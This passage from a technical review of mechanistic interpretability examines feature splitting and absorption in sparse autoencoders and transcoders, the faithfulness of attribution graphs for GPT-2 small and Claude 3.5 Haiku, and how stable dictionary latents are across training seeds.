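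Averaging over prompts could remove all ten latents, just as it could remove the three "blue" ones. That would also remove the variable that L10H0 uses to choose between the names. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns would leave out this step even without averaging.

Occlusion would cause a different error. For most prompts, the circuit would have a node for Mary in the query but none for John. John's contribution would end up in the error node or in latents with other labels, so the analyst would underestimate how much the head depends on the repeated name.

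### Later tests on known mechanisms

Dictionaries have done better elsewhere in the same circuit. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers decomposed the attention output of layer 5 at the second "John" and found three latents that carried the order signal. All three appeared to depend on whether the name had first occurred before or after "and". When the researchers changed almost everything else about the prompts in the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at that token, the model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. The latents led to a more exact version of the human-defined variable, and each had a recognisable meaning.

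IO names also remain easier to find than S names. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an SAE with 1,024 latents trained on layer 9 at the final token. Each of the 16 names tested had at least one latent that fired strongly when it was the IO name and weakly or not at all when it was the S name. This agrees with the earlier finding for IO names, but a search for such contrasts can't show whether the order of the names has its own latent.

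Researchers have since generalized this kind of comparison. Entrants to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, try to match known variables, such as the carried 1 in addition, to parts of a model's activations. They may use SAE latents, neurons or other directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains on this test from low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Only one team entered that track, so the result is better evidence of the promise of those methods than of the limits of SAEs.

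Another known mechanism in GPT-2 small provides the closest parallel to over-splitting. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model favours later years. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier identified MLP neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents to this prompt. The attribution graph contained relevant latents, but some were very narrow. One contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for year 11, which seems closer to looking up a special case than to comparing numbers.

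The narrow latents don't show that the transcoder broke up the whole comparison. Goodfire selected latents from a graph for a single prompt with year 11, which favours latents specialised for that year, whereas the earlier study combined evidence from many prompts. The latent that contributed only for year 11 in this test also fired before various small numbers in ordinary text. The researchers also did not group similar latents into supernodes, a step that might have recombined some of the narrow ones.

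## Split features in attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's circuit-tracing team also found overly narrow latents in its own transcoders. Some of these transcoders replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Nobody has an independent account of Haiku's circuits to compare the latents with, so the team needed another way to tell what a latent should do.

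### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" latent that fired on all of them. Every latent fired on only some of the prompts, and latents seemed to be less general in larger transcoders.

Requiring a latent to fire on all twelve prompts is a strict standard. If a latent fires on 95% of such prompts, independently each time, it has a 54% chance of passing. If it fires on 80%, the chance is 7%. The failure alone therefore doesn't show how finely the transcoder divided the concept.

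The trend with size is better evidence of splitting, but stricter sparsity could explain part of it, as it did for the gaps in Peng and colleagues' "a" latent. The transcoders for Haiku had between 300,000 and 30 million latents, and the team raised the sparsity penalty with size because L0 would otherwise have increased. L0 fell instead, so the larger transcoders were also sparser.

The result also fits absorption, since a general latent might fire on nine of the prompts while narrower latents fire instead on the other three. Ameisen and colleagues treat the test as an example of splitting and describe absorption separately, as something that could produce a latent for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the narrow latents contain a direction that a more general latent also has, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".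 A reference direction would be easy to find because the model has a fixed output vector for "during".

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that neither splitting nor absorption appears by default in their transcoders. This is weak evidence about Haiku because they studied smaller open models and used transcoders that each cover a single layer.

### Grouping latents by hand

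The team handles splitting by grouping related latents into a supernode. On the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later latents, so the team drew them as one box.

The team had no fixed rule for grouping latents. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped latents that fired in similar contexts, promoted similar outputs or had similar edges. They tried clustering algorithms, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

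To connect a source group $S$ to a target group $T$, they average over the target's latents:

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t},$$

where $A'_{ts}$ is the share of latent $t$'s input that comes from latent $s$, and $x_t$ is the share of its input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose one target latent gets 90% of its input from outside the group, including 60% from $S$. Another gets 10% from outside, including 5% from $S$, and the rest from the first latent. The edge is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05)/(0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 0.55, while a plain average would be about 0.33. The formula gives little weight to latents that mostly pass on what other members of the group supply.

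On a single prompt, grouping latents can recover much of what splitting loses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph had a "Texas" supernode between "Dallas" and "say Austin". When they inhibited that group in the real model and activated the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They chose the groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't have adjusted the membership to fit the result. This is good evidence that the group as a whole carries the identity of the state.

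It is weaker evidence about the individual members. One of the "Texas" latents fires on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part is irrelevant to the Dallas prompt but could matter on another prompt, and the label omits it. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the team included a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

The number of latents in a supernode also affects the results of interventions. In the acronym graph, "say D_" contains six latents and "say _A" only one. Reversing the sign of "say _A" had little effect on the output, which the team attributes partly to its having a single latent. Reversing it at five times the original strength did have an effect. Differences between the effects of two supernodes at the same setting therefore partly reflect how many latents each contains.

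A group can include an absorbing latent if the analyst recognises its role. In the simplified acronym graph, the path runs from "Digital" to "say D_" with no "starts with D" node in between. Haiku may have no such intermediate concept on this prompt, or the "Digital" latents may have absorbed it, as latent 1085 absorbed "starts with S". The grouping is equally reasonable in both cases, so an analyst can't use it to tell which is true.

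Comparing prompts is harder still. If three "say 'during'" latents fire on one prompt and three others on another, the two graphs share no latents even if the mechanism is the same, as with the order variable in GPT-2 small. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues call the generalisation they measure a lower bound. Comparing supernodes instead gives complete overlap, but only because the analyst gave both groups the same name. If the model had two different mechanisms for saying "during", the analyst would overestimate how far either one generalises.

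### An unreadable graph and a misleading one

Some failures are easy to see. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters and capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. Refusal-related latents were active on the "Assistant:" tokens, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so the team could not trace the source of the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts.

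An analyst who sees that graph knows not to draw a conclusion from it, but when a concept is absorbed, the graph has no visible sign of the problem, as with the graph for "short".

The usual scores for graphs measure only the visible kind of failure. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error node. If the output gets 80% of its input from a latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from an error node, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The *completeness score*, which is more lenient, is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more.

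*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) uses both scores to compare cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model. Its method selects the 360 highest-scoring latents at each token from all 36 layers together, while the standard TopK rule takes ten from each layer. This change raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902. Less influence therefore passes through error nodes, but the latents could be just as split or absorbed as before. In the worked example of "short", the error node is zero, so both scores would be a perfect 1.

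More active latents can also raise the replacement score. A transcoder with a learned threshold for each latent had the worst reconstruction in the comparison but the second-highest score, 0.589. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to the transcoder's 452 active latents per token, which provide more paths for influence to avoid error nodes.

These limits matter for safety audits. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be at most modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance they would have missed one.

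### Distance and dictionary size

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the replacement model responds to changes as the real model does. They used the version that underlies an attribution graph, corrected to match the real model exactly on the original prompt. They disturbed both models at one token position, for example by changing an earlier latent, and compared the resulting changes at each later layer.

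In their 18-layer research model, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the disturbance, and a squared error of about 0.4 relative to the real change. If two vectors have equal length and that cosine similarity, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length. We would therefore expect these figures if the replacement got the size of the change about right and most of the error was in its direction.

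The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its size could become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the original activations better, but when those activations changed, they did slightly worse on the direction of the change and clearly worse on its size. The team suspects that the errors in size arise because the replacement does not recompute the normalisation that rescales activations in the real model.

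The graphs did better at ranking nearby effects. On 20 prompts, the team ablated every latent in the graph and measured how much later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's estimates of influence. But some agreement is built in, because the experiment changes the activation along the same decoder direction used to calculate the edge. Indirect effects, which pass through further latents, are the more demanding test.

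### How a transcoder can memorise what the model computes

Unlike an SAE, which only has to describe an activation, a transcoder also has to stand in for a computation, and it can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues use *mechanistic faithfulness* to mean using the same mechanism as the original model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how the sparsity penalty can undermine it, though Olah presents the work as preliminary and has low confidence in its claims.

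The model to be replaced computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It can do this with two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. When Olah trained transcoders on random sparse inputs, they recovered these neurons almost exactly. He then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that detected $p$ and produced the whole answer for it. The latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$.

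This closely resembles what happened to "starts with S" on the word "short". Three active latents become one, so the sparsity penalty falls while the output stays correct. Olah found that such latents become more common as the product of repetition and sparsity rises.

In a transcoder, the merged latent also computes the wrong function. Suppose it adds $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to the output. On $p$, it correctly gives (1, 1, 1) for the first three numbers. If the first input drops to 0.9, the model outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the merged latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph for $p$ would show all three inputs contributing to all three outputs, even though the model handles each number separately.

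A latent for one repeated input is not always a mistake, because language models memorise some text. An analyst can't tell from the latent alone whether the model memorised the input or only the transcoder did.

Olah proposes penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the true model's Jacobian is nonzero only on the diagonal, but with the merged latent, the entries that link different numbers are nonzero too. The penalty removed the memorising latent, although some of the other latents remained slightly rotated. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in language models. If one concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the model's Jacobian contains traces of those other things, which a good transcoder should leave out.

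Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a real transcoder, for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with that of the MLP and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely copied single neurons, and the other latents reached only about 0.05 on their own. Most of the dictionary therefore matches the MLP's Jacobian poorly, but given Olah's point about superposition, we can't read 0.3 as the share of the mechanism that the transcoder captures.

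### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders add another source of error, because one latent can write to many later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of "Copenhagen" latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But it also left out an interaction in the single-layer graph, where "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforced each other. If the real model has that interaction, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

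A 2026 study, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tests the problem on a model whose steps the researchers set by hand. The model takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is +1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

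The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i$ is 1 and the answer is true. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only $e$ is 1, so $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A circuit built from this transcoder would go from the inputs to the answer in one step. The real model can't produce the answer without the second neuron, which depends on the results of the first layer. Single-layer transcoders kept the two steps.

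The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. Two latents, each with coefficient 1 and a decoder direction of length 1, have a total penalty of 2. One cross-layer latent with coefficient 1 that writes both outputs has a penalty of about 1.41, because its combined decoder vector has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. Merging "short" with "starts with S" reduces the penalty by the same amount. A TopK rule doesn't penalize the extra output, because it counts only active latents.

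### Disagreement over the shortcut

One reader questioned whether the shortcut matters, since a single layer can compute this function. The researchers replied that the transcoder is supposed to explain how the original model computes it, and the original model uses two steps.

Another reader wanted to see the two systems disagree on inputs outside the training set, because an unfaithful circuit matters mainly when it leads to wrong predictions. Suppose the four lookup latents that write "true" in the hand-built model have the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, with the signs changed to fit each case. They give the correct answer on all 16 inputs. On (2, −1, 1, 1), however, the real model has $e = 2$ and therefore $i = 1$, but all four lookup latents are 0. The researchers agreed that such a test would be useful, but they consider faithfulness stricter, since two different methods of multiplication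 can agree on every input.

Trained language models provide suggestive evidence that cross-layer transcoders may prefer early shortcuts. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in the same way used similar numbers in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues found a less extreme pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their transcoder used the most latents in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, but it also used 13.8 in the third layer, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last. They too attribute this to the small penalty for writing to later layers.

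The study's most detailed example is a sentence from the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Single-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that the model had memorised the licence.

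The intervention shows that the verb direction affects the real model's output, so a graph without it is probably incomplete, but it doesn't show that the shortcut caused the omission. The two kinds of transcoder came from different training projects, and the cross-layer one may just have failed to learn that latent. The researchers acknowledge that the memorisation account could be right and that the single-layer graph could contain steps the model doesn't take.

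They suggested removing this advantage by penalising each layer's decoder separately, so that the penalty for two outputs would be 2 instead of 1.41. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how L0 varied between layers. This is a reason to doubt that the combined-length penalty is the main cause of the imbalance, although L0 is only an indirect sign of faithfulness.

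Shabalin and Piotrowski provide further preliminary evidence from two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They interpret this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the same pattern would appear if the latents captured concepts that the model represents across several layers, as cross-layer transcoders are designed to do.

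Interventions on the original model remain the best check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs tests only behaviour, but that results such as Haiku's "Sacramento" are partly independent of the replacement because the real model produces them. How independent they are depends on where the researcher intervenes. Suppose a researcher gives the Boolean model the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and removes the lookup latent's contribution to both layers. The answer disappears, as the one-step graph predicts, because the intervention has deleted it directly. If the researcher removes only the contribution to the first layer, the graph predicts that the answer will survive. In the real model, $e$ and $g$ fall to 0, so $i$ does too, which shows that the graph omits a step.

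## Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Interventions on the real model can show that a graph leaves out a step, but not whether a second dictionary trained the same way would supply the same nodes. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If changing only the seed changes a dictionary's latents, some of the nodes in a circuit depend on those random starting weights.

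### Deciding when two latents match

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, because shuffling them leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Latent 12 in one run therefore has no particular relation to latent 12 in another, so researchers need a rule for pairing latents across runs before they can count how many recur.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on encoder rows and once on decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each run. A simpler rule matches each latent to the one with the nearest decoder direction in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same partner.

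The choice between these two ways of pairing makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used the simpler rule in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and when they switched to one-to-one pairing, the sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%. The threshold matters more, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so two "matching" latents can differ considerably. The treatment of sign can also matter. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine, which would match two latents pointing in opposite directions, even though they would push the reconstruction opposite ways because coefficients are never negative.

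All these rules compare weights. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the similarity of two decoder directions does not limit how similarly the latents fire, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose two dictionaries each have one latent for a lowercase "l" and one for a capital "L", and all four latents share the decoder direction "starts with L". The lowercase latent from one dictionary and the capital latent from the other have a cosine similarity of 1 but never fire together. Conversely, latents for two concepts that always occur together fire on the same inputs, but their directions can be orthogonal.

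Decoder matching seems to work reasonably well between seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared when matched latents fired in dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70M. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for second-best matches. This is more reassuring than what Peng and colleagues found across widths, where the "a" latent kept its direction but stopped firing on many of its words.

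Even latents from different seeds that fire together can affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies the image model DINOv2, recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effect on the output. The share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Testing effects on the output is more relevant to circuits, but most published match rates compare only weights.

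### A third of the latents in common

In the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested, Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each for the same MLP shared only 30% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42%, even though they were trained on the same text in the same order.

The team then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia activations. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to recur.

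The latents without a counterpart, which the team calls orphans, scored lower on average than the others when a language model used a written description to predict where each latent fires, but some scored highly. One orphan, which scored 0.87 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst who had trained only the second dictionary might never have learned that the first latent could exist.

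Agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries got wider and as TopK dictionaries used more active latents, and it rose with longer training. It was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last layer. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Leask and colleagues used smaller dictionaries with this penalty, which helps to explain why they found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width.

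Raising L0 reduces absorption, but in TopK dictionaries it also makes the latents depend more on the seed. Paulo and Belrose take these opposite trends as a sign that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. This inference seems right, although their evidence on absorption comes from other dictionaries.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With two runs, researchers can only say whether a latent recurred once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. The data and their order were the same every time. For each latent $i$ in one of the dictionaries, they estimated a reappearance probability:

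$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a latent whose cosine similarity to } i \text{ is at least } 0.7}{95}.$$

They called a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ was at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (a match in at most four). Depending on the comparison, 45% to 52% of the latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75.

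That average is the figure to compare with a pairwise match rate such as 42%. The share of unstable latents is much smaller than the share missing from any single other run, because it includes only latents that almost never recur. Of the 25% of latents that fail to match between two typical runs, unstable latents account for at most 10 percentage points and stable ones for fewer than 3. At least half of the mismatches therefore involve latents that recur in some runs but not in others.

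Training for longer doesn't remove the problem. As the team increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8%. It also depended on the layer. In GPT-2, it was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. Gemma-2-2B showed the same trend with smaller numbers, but Pythia-160M did not. At layer 7, its unstable share rose from 6% with 16,384 latents to 47% with 65,536.

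Unstable latents often respond to substrings, such as "Tor" at the start of words, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

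### Removing stable and unstable latents

The team next asked how much each group contributes. They removed a random set of latents from the reconstruction and measured how much less of the activations' variance it explained. They also put the reduced reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one. That should remove about 1.6 times as many firings from the unstable group, which would, if anything, overstate the importance of unstable latents. Removing them still had only a small effect on reconstruction and a modest one on prediction, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage. The team also tested versions that scaled the reduced reconstruction back to its original length,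 because removing latents shrinks it.

This is good evidence that a typical unstable latent contributes little on ordinary text. But the experiment leaves out the latents between the two groups, and those latents cause at least half of the mismatches. It also averages the loss over many tokens, so a latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens can barely affect the result, even if it is decisive for those tokens.

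### Two pairs of axes for one plane

A latent can fail to recur even when the new dictionary contains the same information. To see how, take a plane and describe its points with two different pairs of latents. The first pair has decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both can rebuild the activation (1, 2) exactly:

$$\begin{aligned} (1,2) &= 1\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1) \\ &= 2\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 1\,(-0.6,\,0.8). \end{aligned}$$

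Each pair uses two active latents with positive coefficients. If all the activations lie between the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), both pairs reconstruct all of them, so reconstruction error doesn't favor either pair. Two runs could then settle on different axes for the same plane, which is known as basis ambiguity.

The sparsity penalty can often break the tie between the two pairs. For (1, 2), the coefficients add up to 3 with either pair. For (2, 2), they add up to 4 with the first pair (2 and 2) but 3.2 with the second (2.8 and 0.4). The penalty favours one pair unless such differences cancel out over the data. A TopK rule limits only the number of active latents, so both pairs remain equally good. The ambiguity also requires at least two latents to be active together, so a higher $k$ gives it more opportunities to arise.

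This fits the results for different kinds of SAE on GPT-2. The table lists some of the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, all with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent, and here it also had a sparsity penalty.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
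| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Lim and colleagues found an extreme case of instability. At each of three settings of $k$, they trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents from different random seeds, and they called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3.4% were stable at $k = 256$, which is half the dimension of the activations. Most latents in the $k = 256$ dictionaries rarely or never fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

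### Does the subspace recur?

If basis ambiguity explains instability, the unstable latents of two runs should cover the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which one run's unstable latents vary and measured how well these directions accounted for another run's unstable latents. The first run's directions did almost as well as the other run's own.

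Some of this agreement would arise anyway, because both dictionaries describe the same activations and the region is large. The unstable latents fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, as estimated by effective rank, while an equal number of stable latents fill about 620. In a more specific test, the team trained a classifier on one run to tell unstable latents from the rest by their decoder directions. On a different run, it reached an F1 of roughly 0.7, nearly as high as on the original. Calling every latent unstable would give an F1 of only about 0.2, so the unstable latents seem to occupy a recognisable part of the space in every run.

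The researchers also built a synthetic example with 100 true concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight concepts. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic concepts almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 concepts in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the region they covered was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

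The example shows that crowding concepts into few dimensions is enough to make latents unstable. However, rotation of axes within a plane probably doesn't fully explain the instability, even here. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent matches every direction within 46° on either side, a quarter of the circle, so four latents spread evenly around the plane would match every direction in it. A rate of 0.25 suggests that the runs put fewer than four latents in the plane, or learned latents that mixed it with directions outside it. In a space of several hundred dimensions, by contrast, rotated axes easily fail to match, because even an equal mix of three axes falls below the threshold for each of them.

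In the synthetic example, the concepts in the plane could still be recovered. The team took activations where exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. The remainders clustered around the true directions, and the cluster centres matched the concepts much better than the unstable latents had. But this procedure requires knowing how many concepts to look for, and adding the recovered directions to the dictionary didn't improve its reconstruction.

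Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred more often, which complicates this explanation. They had expected these latents to be less stable, since a crowded region would leave more freedom to rotate. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity to a latent's ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding alone was enough to identify the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Using six such statistics, all from a single run, raised the figure to 87%.

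In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, matched latents fired together even more consistently than in the most isolated tenth, so the pattern isn't just due to crowded latents passing the threshold more easily. The result is evidence against a version of basis ambiguity in which the unstable latents form tight clusters. It is compatible with the version that Gerasimov and colleagues describe, because a region with hundreds of dimensions has room for many latents that are far apart.

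### A model that has learned nothing

As a control, the same team trained SAEs on the activations of a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable, and unstable ones outnumbered them across a wide range of thresholds. Language models could still describe many of the latents well enough to predict where they fired.

A random network's activations still depend on which tokens it receives, so a latent can respond to a recognisable set of words without representing a learned concept. A convincing label therefore can't distinguish the trained model from the random one. Because recurrence between seeds can, it is a useful check on labels, although a latent that recurs could still reflect something in the activations that later layers ignore.

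### Pooling latents from several runs

If about half the latents recur in nearly every run, an analyst could keep those and discard the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several runs, removed any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining direction recurred. They then initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

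The pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as the original and had far fewer unstable latents, even when the pool came from a modest number of runs. A dictionary built from the least frequently recurring directions did worse than one started from random weights and given the same brief training. On SAEBench, the pooled dictionary was slightly better than a standard one at classifying text with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and at describing latents (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests of removing one concept while leaving others alone.

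During the brief training, some of the pooled latents drifted back towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that such directions help with reconstruction and that the usual training objective favours them. Pooling also takes a lot of compute, since it requires several complete dictionaries to produce one, and it would not fix a distortion shared by every run.

### When dictionaries agree

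Several studies report much higher agreement than 30%. For text embeddings from a Gemini model, Peng and colleagues trained one additional dictionary at each of three widths and matched latents by decoder direction. With 512 latents, 91.8% had a match. With 4,096 the figure was 87.0%, and with 32,768 it was 54.5%. (The widest pair also had a looser sparsity limit, with 64 active latents per text instead of 32.)

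The smallest dictionary in this literature has the highest agreement between runs. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with only 15 latents to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. Between pairs of five runs, an average of 14 of the 15 latents matched (93.3%). Each activation was an average over a whole sentence, which would blur many word-level differences. The researchers contrast their dictionary with large ones, so their result is no reason to expect similar agreement from the dictionaries used for circuits.

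| Activations | Latents | Average share matched between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence averages, 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | 30% |

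The models, sparsity limits and matching rules differ between rows, so width is not the only possible cause of the decline. The number of matched latents rises even as their share falls. In the Gemini dictionaries, it rises from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856, while the number of unmatched latents also grows.

Peng and colleagues' theory suggests a reason. It guarantees recovery only for the more common concepts, so two runs could fill their remaining latents with different rarer ones. An orphan would then be a real concept that the other dictionary had no room for. If the cause is basis ambiguity instead, an orphan would be another way of describing something that both dictionaries contain. The latent for Supreme Court citations looks like the first kind, and many of the word fragments in GPT-2 could be the second. Pooling orphans from many runs could help separate the two kinds, since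 new concepts would reduce the reconstruction error and new axes for the same plane would not.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) reports apparently very high agreement, but its result is not comparable with the others. The researchers trained SAEs on PaliGemma 2, a Google model that takes images and text, and repeated the training at eight layers with a different seed and data order. They then compared latents that had the same index in both dictionaries. The average cosine similarity was 0.93, and only 0.44% of latents had a better match at a different index.

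But the team started these SAEs from the Gemma Scope dictionary for the language model inside PaliGemma 2, not from random weights, and varied only the seed and data order. Comparing latents by number makes sense only because both runs began with the same latents in the same places. The training also changed little, since more than 96% of the latents kept essentially their original direction. The 0.93 therefore shows that the additional training is repeatable, but not that two independent dictionaries would agree.

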